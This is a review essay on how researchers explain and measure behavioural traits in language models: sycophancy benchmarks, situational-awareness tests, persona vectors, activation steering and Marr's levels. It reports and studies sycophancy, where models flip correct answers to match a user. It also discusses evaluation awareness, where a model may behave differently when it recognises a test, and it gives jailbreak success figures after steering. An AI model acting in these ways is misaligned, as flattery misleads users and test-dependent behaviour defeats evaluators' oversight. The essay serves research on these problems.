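# Levels of explanation for behavioural traits in language models

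## Behaviour, features and circuits as levels of explanation

Large language models are neural networks trained to continue text. The chat assistants built on them show recognisable tendencies. For example, some flatter their users, and some act differently when a prompt looks like a test. Some researchers explain these tendencies using only a model's inputs and outputs. Others examine the numbers the model computes while it processes a text, looking for properties that the numbers encode or for the chain of parts that turns a question into an answer. This study of a network's internal workings is called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that approaches within the field differ in what they treat as the object of explanation. In that sense, a level of explanation is the kind of thing an explanation refers to, which may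 be behaviour, features or circuits.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows the difference. A model correctly answers D, helium, to a four-option science question. When it gets the same question with an added sentence in which the user says they believe the answer is B, hydrogen, it answers B, although the first run showed that it could pick the right option.

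A behavioural account of the switch describes how answers depend on prompts. Across many questions that the model gets right when asked plainly, it adopts the user's wrong answer in a measurable share of cases, perhaps more often when the user sounds confident. A feature account describes something the model represents internally, such as the user favouring B, and how the answer changes when a researcher strengthens or weakens that representation. A circuit account traces how a few components carry the user's opinion to where the model forms its answer, and how the components that look up the answer then retrieve hydrogen instead of helium. All three accounts could be true of the same event.

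### Traits, sycophancy and awareness

A trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, so one switched answer is not enough to show that a model has a trait. Researchers need to test many prompts, preferably ones that differ in more than wording.

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users even when they are wrong. Following earlier work, Chen and colleagues separate sycophantic praise, which is unwarranted flattery, from sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer to match what the user says or wants. The helium case is an instance of agreement. (If the model had never been able to pick helium, its answer of hydrogen might have been plain ignorance. For this reason they kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the user's opinion.)

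Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its use of that knowledge. For example, a model shows situational awareness when it declines to describe this morning's news because its training data ended months ago. Evaluation awareness is the part of situational awareness that concerns whether someone is testing the model. Neither term implies anything about conscious experience.

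Sycophantic agreement is easier to detect from behaviour than evaluation awareness. A researcher can test for sycophancy by comparing a model's responses to a prompt that includes the user's opinion and one that does not. By contrast, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that a model that passes a safety test may have learned to recognise test-like contexts and adjust its behaviour in them. Its outputs in the test could be identical to those of a safe model. A model could also recognise that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, and its outputs would not reveal that awareness either.

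### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models in which Chen and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, has 32 layers.

Each layer reads the vector at every token position and adds something to it. The running vector at a position is the residual stream. After three layers it is a sum:

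h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃)

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector, each a is the combined output of one layer's attention heads, and each m is the output of that layer's block of neurons. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, which Barez and colleagues also omit for simplicity.) Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can examine what one term contributed, and delete or replace it. But the terms are not independent, because the model computes a₂ from a stream that already contains a₁, so a change to an early term affects the terms after it.

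An attention head moves information from one token position to another. For each position, it computes weights over the tokens it can access and adds to the stream a mixture of information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The blocks of neurons work on each position separately. In the helium case, the model produces its answer from the vector at the last position of the prompt. The user's "B" is some way earlier, so only attention heads can bring that information to the last position.

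A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. A neuron is a single unit in one of the blocks, and its activation is a single number. Many neurons respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, so researchers have turned to directions instead, which are vectors in the space of activations along which they think some property varies. To measure how strongly an activation vector h expresses the property that goes with a direction v, they multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. This method relies on the hypothesis that models represent properties as directions. The hypothesis holds well for many concepts, but Barez and colleagues list counterexamples in which a model stores information in some other shape.

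A feature is a property that a model represents internally. In practice, researchers usually identify it with a direction in activation space, or with one unit of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few units from a large learned set. The survey's definition is stricter than much everyday usage because it requires the internal structure both to predict the presence of a concept and to causally affect how the model expresses it.

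A diagram can represent a model's whole computation, with nodes for its parts and arrows for the flow of information between them. A circuit is a portion of this diagram whose parts together carry out the computation behind some behaviour. The nodes may be whole components, such as attention heads, or features.

### Reading and changing activations

Four techniques recur in work on traits.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off a model's activations, such as whether the user has stated an opinion. Researchers usually score it by AUROC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation of two classes. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare a probe to an apparatus that reconstructs a word from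 the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. The apparatus can recover the word from the ripples even though the pond doesn't use the information.

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations, or subtracting one, and observing how its behaviour changes. Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to find out what depends on it.

Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher saves the activations from "The capital of France is", then runs "The capital of Germany is" and replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component carries information that helps determine the answer.

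Steering, ablation and patching are interventions, whereas a probe on its own is only an observation. Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic interpretability only if it examines a model's internals and supports its causal claims by intervening on them.

### Marr's three levels

The idea of levels of explanation for minds and machines is usually traced to David Marr, a vision researcher who set out three levels in 1982. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves and why. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns one into the other. The implementation level concerns the physical system that carries out the procedure.

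Marr illustrated the levels with a machine that adds up prices. The computational level describes what the machine does, which is addition, and why addition is appropriate, which is that shoppers expect the same total whatever order the items come in. The algorithmic level describes whether the machine uses Arabic, Roman or binary numerals. The implementation level describes whether it is built from gears or transistors.

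People often drop the "why" from the computational level. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that this loses half of the level. One of their examples is a small brainstem network that receives signals about the eye's velocity and outputs signals about its position. The "what" is that the network integrates. The "why" lies outside the network. The eye's position is the integral of its velocity, so a network that multiplied or factorised would send the eye to the wrong place.

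*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. Its computational-level analysis starts from the training objective, which is to predict the next token. This objective suggests that a model will do better when the correct output is a common piece of text, even on tasks where frequency should be irrelevant. For example, when the older model GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" far more often.

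Ku and colleagues borrow purely behavioural experiments from cognitive psychology for the algorithmic level. When researchers had GPT-3 rate the similarity of musical tones, the ratings fell as the tones moved apart and rose again at the octave, as human ratings do. A helix is the best spatial model of such ratings, and from this the researchers infer something about how GPT-3 represents pitch, without examining its internals. Ku and colleagues place neurons, circuits, sparse autoencoders and patching at the implementation level, as the counterpart of neuroscience.

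### Why the two schemes do not line up

It is tempting to lay behaviour, features and circuits over Marr's levels one to one. The fit is poor.

Behaviour is better thought of as evidence that bears on both of Marr's upper levels, the computational and the algorithmic, than as the computational level itself. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI systems, equates its behavioural level with Marr's computational level, understood as the mapping from inputs to outputs, the goal of the system. But if Bechtel and Shagrir are right about the "why", describing a mapping is not enough for a computational explanation. "The model adopts the user's answer" describes a mapping. A computational explanation would add why a system trained in this way should end up with that mapping, for instance because the people who rated its answers during training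 liked agreement. Behaviour can also be evidence about the algorithmic level, as in the tone experiment, which uses it to reach conclusions about representations.

Researchers disagree about which level features and circuits belong to. Ku and colleagues put them at the implementation level, and Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, likewise treat neurons, circuits and modules as different degrees of abstraction within implementation. Millière and Buckner say that mechanistic interpretability aims at the algorithmic level, as do Davies and Khakzar (2024) in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. Davies and Khakzar note that Marr's middle level always had two halves, representations and algorithms. They see research on features as the study of representations, and research on circuits as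 the study of the operations performed on them.

The algorithmic reading is mostly the better one, and the helium case shows why. Bechtel and Shagrir distinguish the algorithmic level by a pattern of organisation that mechanisms built from different parts could share. One such pattern is that the user's opinion reaches the last position early and biases the answer lookup that follows. Chen and colleagues found it in three models from different developers, although in two of them the opinion was spread over a broader set of attention heads. The list of heads in one model is closer to implementation. A typical circuit study reports both the pattern and the heads, but the pattern explains the switch.

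Even if features and circuits share a level in Marr's sense, they differ as parts differ from the whole they compose. Bechtel and Shagrir call part-whole levels "levels of organisation" and insist that Marr meant levels of analysis instead. A gear and the clock movement it belongs to are at different levels of organisation, but Marr's questions apply to both: what it is for, how it does it, and what it is made of. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) likewise treats features as parts of circuits, which it defines as features linked by weights, the network's learned connection strengths. Millière and Buckner describe circuits as chains of operations that detect some features and turn them into others.

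In the helium case, a representation of "the user favours B" would be one part of a circuit that also includes the components that write it into the stream and those that later read it. A researcher can find the feature without knowing which components write or read it, or find the components without knowing what information passes between them. Since a feature and a circuit that contains it are not rival explanations, there is somewhat less reason to argue over which level explains a trait best.

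The part-whole picture fits only some circuits literally. In many circuit studies, including that of Chen and colleagues, the nodes are attention heads, which pass features along. Features are then part of the process but not nodes in the diagram. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* notes that more recent circuits have learned features as their nodes. The picture fits those circuits literally.

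Even with composition set aside, Marr's levels are hard to separate in a language model. In *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, Angelou (2025) finds the scheme useful but calls it a leaky abstraction, a programmer's term for a simplification that doesn't fully hide the details it was meant to hide. Angelou argues that the boundary between one level and the next tends to be a choice that needs justification.

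Applying Marr's levels to a language model requires choosing what counts as implementation and which system the levels describe. If the implementation is the chips in a data centre, then every neuron and weight belongs to the algorithm. Ku and colleagues instead treat the neurons and weights as the implementation, which leaves the chips out of the analysis, though they concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Davies and Khakzar discuss earlier work by Hamrick and Mohamed that applied Marr's levels to the process of training a network, with the learning procedure as the algorithm and the network's architecture as the implementation. That is a good analysis of training, but it leaves out what the finished network represents, which is what anyone asking about sycophancy wants to know.

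Angelou proposes a pragmatist remedy that draws on the philosophy of cognitive neuroscience. On such a view, a researcher who calls the heads behind the helium switch "the algorithm" or "the implementation" has to say what the label helps to explain.

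## Describing a trait from behaviour alone

To establish a trait from behaviour alone, a researcher defines which acts count as showing the trait, writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the trigger, and scores the outputs. The researcher then checks that the tendency holds across items and predicts answers to new ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to measure sycophantic agreement (the numbers here are invented). The act that counts is giving up a correct answer for a wrong one that the user has stated. The researcher takes 200 four-option questions and writes each one twice, once plainly and once with a sentence in which the user favours a particular wrong option. The model answers 160 of the plain questions correctly. When it gets those 160 again with the user's opinion added, it moves to the user's answer on 40 of them. Its sycophancy rate is

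40 / 160 = 25%

The rate leaves out the 40 questions that the model got wrong at the start, which matters when comparing models. Suppose a weaker model gets only 80 of the 200 plain questions right and flips on 32 of those. Its rate is 32/80, or 40%, compared with 25% for the first model. Dividing by all 200 questions would give the weaker model 16% and the first model 20%, making the weaker model look less sycophantic.

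Some answers would have changed even without the user's opinion, because chat models usually choose their words partly at random. To measure this, the researcher asks the 160 plain questions a second time. If the first model now gives the option the user would have named in 4 cases (2.5%), the opinion accounts for about 22.5 of the 25 percentage points.

The same 25% average could also reflect a narrower tendency, such as flipping on half of the chemistry questions and none of the physics questions. If the rate is similar across subjects, the researcher can test the model on 100 new questions that it answers correctly when asked plainly, and expect about 25 flips. With samples of this size, anything from about 14 to 36 flips would be consistent with an unchanged rate. Sixty flips would mean that the rate on the first set of questions was a poor predictor of the rate on the second.

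### Four kinds of sycophancy in 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran such comparisons on five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and measured four behaviours.

| Kind | What the user does | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Says they like or dislike a text before asking for comments | Gap in how often the comments are more positive than the baseline | Comments followed the user's taste |
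| "Are you sure?" | Challenges a correct answer without offering another | How often the assistant apologises or changes its answer | Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions |
| Answer | States a hesitant opinion about the answer | Change in accuracy | A wrong suggestion cut accuracy by up to 27% (Llama 2) |
| Mimicry | Credits a famous poem to the wrong poet | How often the analysis repeats the wrong name uncorrected | Frequent, though the assistants could name the right poet when asked |

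They also looked for a cause without examining any language model's internals. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset of human preferences, had GPT-4 label the differences within each pair, and fitted a statistical model to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about six percentage points. So training that rewards what people prefer will reward some agreement with the user.

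### Which acts count

Researchers disagree more about how to define sycophancy than about whether it is a problem. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 covered open agreement with a user's factual or logical error, while only one covered a model quietly lowering its standards to suit a user's presumed ability. In their survey of 106 experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts split over whether softened feedback or a reassuring tone should count.

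The largest effort to measure the less obvious forms is a benchmark that Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, built around the sociological notion of face, a person's desired self-image in a social exchange. They define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, and they measure four forms of it:

- validation, which means affirming the user's feelings or perspective
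- indirectness, which means hedging where clear guidance is due
- framing, which means accepting a questionable premise
- moral sycophancy, which means taking the user's side in a conflict whichever side that is

For validation, indirectness and framing, GPT-4o acts as a judge and marks each response 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if not. A model's score is the average, over all prompts, of its mark minus the mark for a human response to the same prompt:

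S = mean of (s_model − s_human)

A score of 0 means that the model affirms users as often as people do. (For one set of prompts without human responses, they used 0.5 as the human mark.)

A different test measures moral sycophancy using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side. The score is the share of pairs in which the model clears both narrators. Using both versions distinguishes a model that follows the user, which clears whoever is asking, from one with unusual moral views, which would still have to pick a side.

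On ordinary requests for advice, the 11 models tested in 2025 scored on average 47 percentage points above people. The models cleared both sides of a conflict in 48% of pairs on average, with rates from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B.

The moral score may measure more than deference, though, because a model that is reluctant to condemn anyone would also clear both sides. As a possible remedy, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompts in the third person, which meant nobody was asking about their own conduct. GPT-4o's score only fell from 40% to 35%, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 67% to 68%. The rewritten stories presumably still favour one party's perspective, but some of the score looks like general leniency.

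Different definitions of sycophancy can also reverse a model's ranking. Ye and colleagues note that SycEval, a benchmark of how models respond to factual rebuttals, ranks Gemini the most sycophantic model tested, while ELEPHANT ranks it the least.

Newer models still score high. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, November 2026) reports results for four of them, accessed through both the programming interface that researchers normally use and the consumer app. The table gives the share of sycophantic results across all four forms, with no human baseline subtracted.

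| Model | Programming interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek's moral sycophancy rate was 82.3% through the programming interface and 43.0% in the app. Klem and Peters could not tell which part of the apps caused the difference, but hidden instructions to the model are an obvious candidate. The trait therefore belongs to a model in a particular deployment, so a rate measured through the programming interface may be a poor estimate of what the public sees.

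### Testing situational awareness

Situational awareness calls for a different design. Much of it is knowledge, so researchers can ask questions that have right answers. The best-known instrument is the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues released in 2024. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), it has more than 13,000 questions in seven task categories. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes them as testing whether a model knows facts about itself, such as its training data, and whether it can recognise text it wrote, identify the context in which it is running, and follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge. In some questions, the model must judge whether a text comes from an evaluation or from real use, and *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) uses these as a separate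 behavioural test.

A high score is harder to interpret than a high flip rate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that scores on the dataset correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, so the dataset may partly measure general ability. Some correlation is expected, since knowing facts about oneself is a form of factual knowledge. The review also raises a concern that seems more serious, which is that a model may recognise a public benchmark because it has memorised it, or describe its own behaviour using a stock answer from training. Either would earn points without showing that the model can work out its situation in new circumstances.

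### Traits in working agents

The instruments described so far test for a trait named in advance. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao et al., 2026) instead looks for whatever traits appear in records of behaviour. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. The software that connects the model to those tools is called its harness. Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 published records of agent runs and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models.

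Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each step of each run with behaviours such as planning, reasoning and executing. The labels yielded 211 functional features, which describe how often each behaviour occurs, which behaviours occur in the same step, which behaviours follow others, and whether a behaviour comes early or late in the run. One feature, for example, is the probability that a planning step follows a reflection step.

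They then estimated the effects of the task and the harness, subtracted them, and kept only the features that passed three tests:

- **Stability.** Two random halves of a model's runs on the same kind of task had to give similar values (a corrected correlation of at least 0.7).
- **Consistency.** Differences between models on one kind of task had to carry over to others (an average correlation of at least 0.3).
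- **Discrimination.** At least 10% of the variance had to lie between models instead of between runs of the same model.

Only 31 of the 211 features passed. Factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions behind many correlated measures, reduced the 31 to two. A planful model states what it will do next at almost every step. A deliberate model analyses what it has just observed before it acts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the most planful models and GPT-5.1 was the least. (A separate analysis of word use gave four more dimensions, such as how talkative a model is.)

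Planfulness correlated with task success at r = 0.38, while deliberateness did not (r = 0.06). Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that planfulness directly helps. The data don't establish that, because newer models are also more planful (r = 0.42) and are likely to be better at the tasks for many other reasons.

The labels are another weak point. A human annotator and GPT-OSS-120B labelled the same 56 steps, and their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, the labels that the two factors mostly depend on. Random labelling errors would mostly make differences between models harder to detect. But if the labeller responds to phrases people use to introduce a plan, two models that plan equally well could get different scores because they write differently.

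### Asking the model about itself

Zhao and colleagues compared their six factors with the models' answers to a standard human personality inventory, which takes much less work than measuring behaviour. The correlations averaged only 0.11 in absolute value. The strongest correlation in the expected direction was 0.12, between planfulness and self-reported conscientiousness.

Perhaps questionnaires designed for humans contain the wrong questions for language models. To test this, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing too readily or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and their answers formed five consistent dimensions. Contreras then collected 2,500 open-ended responses from the same models. Three language models rated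 the responses, and 151 people rated a subset. The human and model ratings agreed moderately (r = 0.51), but the models' self-descriptions hardly tracked the human ratings (r = 0.09). That correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, though the margin of error includes zero, and it was −0.14 for guardedness. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average.

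More specific questions help in some circumstances. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task and then gave them the task. They varied each model's sampling settings and instructions, and measured how its stated intentions correlated with its behaviour. For sycophancy, the correlation was 0.47 when both came from one conversation and −0.07 when they came from separate conversations. For honesty, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53.

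The reason seems to be that a model's sycophancy depends on what is already in the conversation, including its own answers to the questionnaire. Even under matched settings, its sycophancy in the shared conversation did not correlate with its sycophancy in the separate one (−0.02). These comparisons are within a single model, so they don't show whether some models are reliably more sycophantic than others. But they do mean that a researcher who gives a model the questionnaire and then tests it in the same chat may be measuring an effect of the questionnaire.

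### What behaviour captures and what it loses

Behavioural tests work on closed models such as ChatGPT, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. They also identify the behaviour to be explained. Chen and colleagues needed a set of questions on which the model demonstrably flipped its answer before they could look for a circuit behind sycophantic agreement. A measured rate also predicts behaviour on similar prompts.

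"The same sort" can cover a narrow range. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, such as naming a cat, and compared a neutral question with one ending in "right?". Parikh tested both options in every decision to cancel out a model's own preference between them. When the neutral question was "Is Luna the better choice?", adding "right?" lowered agreement by 7.1 percentage points on average. The drop was 1.4 points when the prompt also named the other option, and 17.0 points when the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?"

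Models seem to resist a user who seeks agreement, by an amount that depends on the baseline. But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often than at baseline when the user ended with "right?", and 14 points more often when the user ended with "maybe?". A developer could train a model to resist one of these phrasings and get a good score on it while the model still gave in to the others.

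The ranking of models changed less across wordings than the size or sign of the effect did. Models' scores under the first wording correlated at 0.79 with their scores when both options were named, and at 0.56 with those under "Should I go with Luna?". This is decent evidence that models differ in some consistent way, even though no single number measures how much a given model defers.

Behaviour alone also does not show what caused it. A model may flip from a right answer to a wrong one because the user stated a different answer, or because the user only asked "Are you sure?". Chen and colleagues found that one set of attention heads carries the stated opinion in the first case, while a different set suppresses the model's original answer in the second. A flip rate that pools the two kinds of prompt would not show this difference.

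### Whether a disposition explains anything

People often complain that trait words explain nothing. Molière mocked a doctor who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. If "sycophantic" only means "tends to give up correct answers to agree with the user", then saying that a model answered "hydrogen" because it is sycophantic seems to restate the observation without explaining it.

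The complaint is fair when the label rests only on the case it is supposed to explain, but it is much weaker once someone has tested the disposition properly. Saying that a glass broke because it was brittle is informative, because it implies that the blow need not have been hard. Similarly, a well-tested disposition to follow stated opinions gives a limited but informative explanation of the hydrogen answer. It rules out the possibilities that the model didn't know the answer, chose at random, or tends to choose the letter B. It also implies that the model would probably have said helium without the user's remark, and might well have chosen option C if the user had favoured that.

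How much a trait label explains depends on how closely it fits the tests. The description "gives up correct answers when a user states a wrong one" has good support for many models, but the broader label "sycophantic" has much less, because two benchmarks can put the same family of models at opposite ends of a ranking.

Even a well-fitted disposition predicts little outside the range in which it was tested. Suppose two models both change their answers on 25% of questions when a user disagrees, one because the user's opinion makes it less certain, the other because it goes along with users while remaining just as certain. If a user then said, "I'm only guessing, so correct me if I'm wrong", the two might well behave differently, and nobody could predict from their identical scores which one would keep its original answer.

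## Traits as directions in a model's activations

Two models can have the same flip rate for different internal reasons. Researchers can look for those reasons by comparing a model's activations when it shows a trait with its activations when it doesn't. If the two groups differ along a consistent direction, researchers can use that direction to measure the trait in new text, and can try to strengthen or weaken the trait by pushing activations along it.

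### Building and using a trait vector

A researcher starts with one set of responses that show the trait and another set that don't, and picks a layer of the model. For each response, they record the residual stream at that layer and average it over the response's tokens, which gives one activation vector h per response. They then average the vectors within each set and subtract:

v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

Here h̄₊ is the mean for responses with the trait and h̄₋ is the mean for responses without it. The result, v, is a difference-in-means vector. To score a new text, the researcher projects its activation vector onto v:

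score = (h · v) / |v|

As before, h · v is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, and |v| is the length of v. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the residual stream while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative α should weaken it.

Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two sycophantic responses have the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two firm responses have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so v = (3, 4), which has length 5. The sycophantic responses score 8.0 and 7.6, and the firm ones score 3.0 and 2.6. A new response at (4, 3) scores

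(4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 4.8

This score is just below 5.3, the midpoint between the two means, so the response is slightly closer to the firm group. Steering moves it to (5.5, 5) with a score of 7.3 when α = 0.5, and to (2.5, 1) with a score of 2.3 when α = −0.5.

Subtraction removes whatever the two sets share, such as their topics if both sets answer the same questions. It keeps every difference between them, including those unrelated to the trait. If the sycophantic responses also contain more apologies, v will partly be an apology vector.

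### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) developed the version of this method that most later work builds on, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Contrastive activation addition reduces noise by averaging the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs of prompts, whereas an earlier method used a single pair.

Each pair contains the same two-option question twice, once followed by the letter of the sycophantic option and once by the letter of the other option. The researchers record activations at the letter, average the differences within pairs, and add the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. They vary which letter marks the sycophantic option because otherwise the vector might encode only the difference between "A" and "B".

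The method worked well for some traits. On 50 held-out questions about corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it, adding the vector to Llama 2 13B raised the average probability of the corrigible option from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Sycophancy was the weakest case. Subtracting the vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic option from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability slightly, to 0.60. In free-text answers from the smaller 7B model, the vector shifted sycophancy in the intended direction both ways. GPT-4 rated these answers for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and the average rose from 0.58 to 1.26 with the vector added and fell to 0.26 with it subtracted.

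### Persona vectors

Contrastive activation addition needs a set of multiple-choice questions for every trait. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, in an Anthropic project published as *Persona Vectors* (2025), automated the process so that it needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, and other groups have since reused the pipeline, which works as follows:

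1. A strong language model turns the description into opposing instructions, such as one to please the user and one to be candid, and writes questions likely to bring out the trait.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. Twenty questions and five phrasings of an instruction give 100 responses.
3. A judge model scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard responses that don't show what they should.
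4. The researchers average the activations over each remaining response and subtract the mean of one set from the mean of the other.
5. They test the vector on a separate set of questions.

The Anthropic project focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To test whether a trait's direction could predict behaviour, it projected the activation at the last token of the prompt onto that direction, before the model had written anything. The projections correlated (r = 0.75 to 0.83) with the trait scores of the responses that followed. Much of this correlation came from differences between prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it, and correlations were weaker among prompts of the same kind. The method is therefore better at detecting an instruction to flatter than at predicting which ordinary question will get a flattering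 answer.

Models whose activations moved further along a trait's vector during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, tended to show more of the trait afterwards (r = 0.76 to 0.97). A researcher can estimate this change before training by comparing the projections of the training responses onto the vector with those of the model's own responses to the same prompts. *Concept Influence* (2026) used this projection difference to filter training data for Qwen2.5-7B. This filtering reduced sycophancy after fine-tuning more than filtering with influence functions, a standard way of estimating how each training example affects a model.

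Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) reran the extraction pipeline unchanged on the same two models and a larger Qwen model in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. Fine-tuning on data that showed a trait raised its expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. Subtracting the vector from the original models during text generation brought expression below 6% in every case.

The directions seem to form long before assistant training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from published checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, saved throughout its training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to continue text, and vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. This is some evidence that assistant training adjusts how readily a model acts sycophantically,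 rather than creating the representation of sycophancy from scratch.

Not every trait can be steered this way. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Steering amplified some traits, including sycophancy, in both models. Nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being goal-oriented, were already so strong that steering added little. gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples needed to build a vector for "evil", although a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model did work. The refusal points to a more general limitation, because persona vectors come from a model following an instruction to act in some way. A model that flatters on request may be in a different internal state from one that gives in to a user unasked.

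### What steering costs

A vector that changes a trait may damage the model in other ways. Researchers often check for this with MMLU and usually find little harm. Panickssery and colleagues tested a sycophancy vector on a version of MMLU with two answer options, where guessing would give the correct answer a probability of 0.50. Subtracting the vector lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.63 to 0.58, and adding it gave 0.64. They describe these effects as insignificant, but the drop removes more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

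Steering with persona vectors can make a model's writing less coherent while barely changing its exam scores, as *Steering at the Source* (2026) found for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice exam needs only one letter from the model, whereas an error in free text affects everything the model writes after it. Amplifying a trait did damage at lower steering strengths than suppressing it did. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered responses averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 when researchers asked for the trait in the prompt instead.

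One problem with the standard method is that it adds the same vector regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out. Methods that first check the activations have other problems. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested one such method on Llama-3.3-70B. It mostly preserved the model's abilities when the target was compassion, but the model's MMLU score dropped by 16 points when the target was honesty. This happened because neutral text fell on the wrong side of the method's honesty boundary, so the method steered it too.

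The Anthropic project also proposed preventative steering, in which developers add the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The vector already supplies the shift that the training data would otherwise produce, so fine-tuning builds less of the trait into the weights. The approach preserves MMLU scores well, and Tang and colleagues found that they varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths.

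They also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, which earlier tests had left out. After Qwen2.5-14B was fine-tuned on hallucination data, 91.2% of attacks in one benchmark succeeded. With strong preventative steering against hallucination, only 6.3% did, although the model still scored 70% for hallucination. Fine-tuning on this data had probably weakened the model's refusals, and steering may have counteracted that. Even so, it is hard to call a vector simply the hallucination direction when it affects refusal far more than hallucination. Side effects of steering can also make a model less safe. In Llama, preventative steering against sycophancy raised the success rate of attacks from 8.2% to 11.9%.

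### Sycophancy in the attention heads

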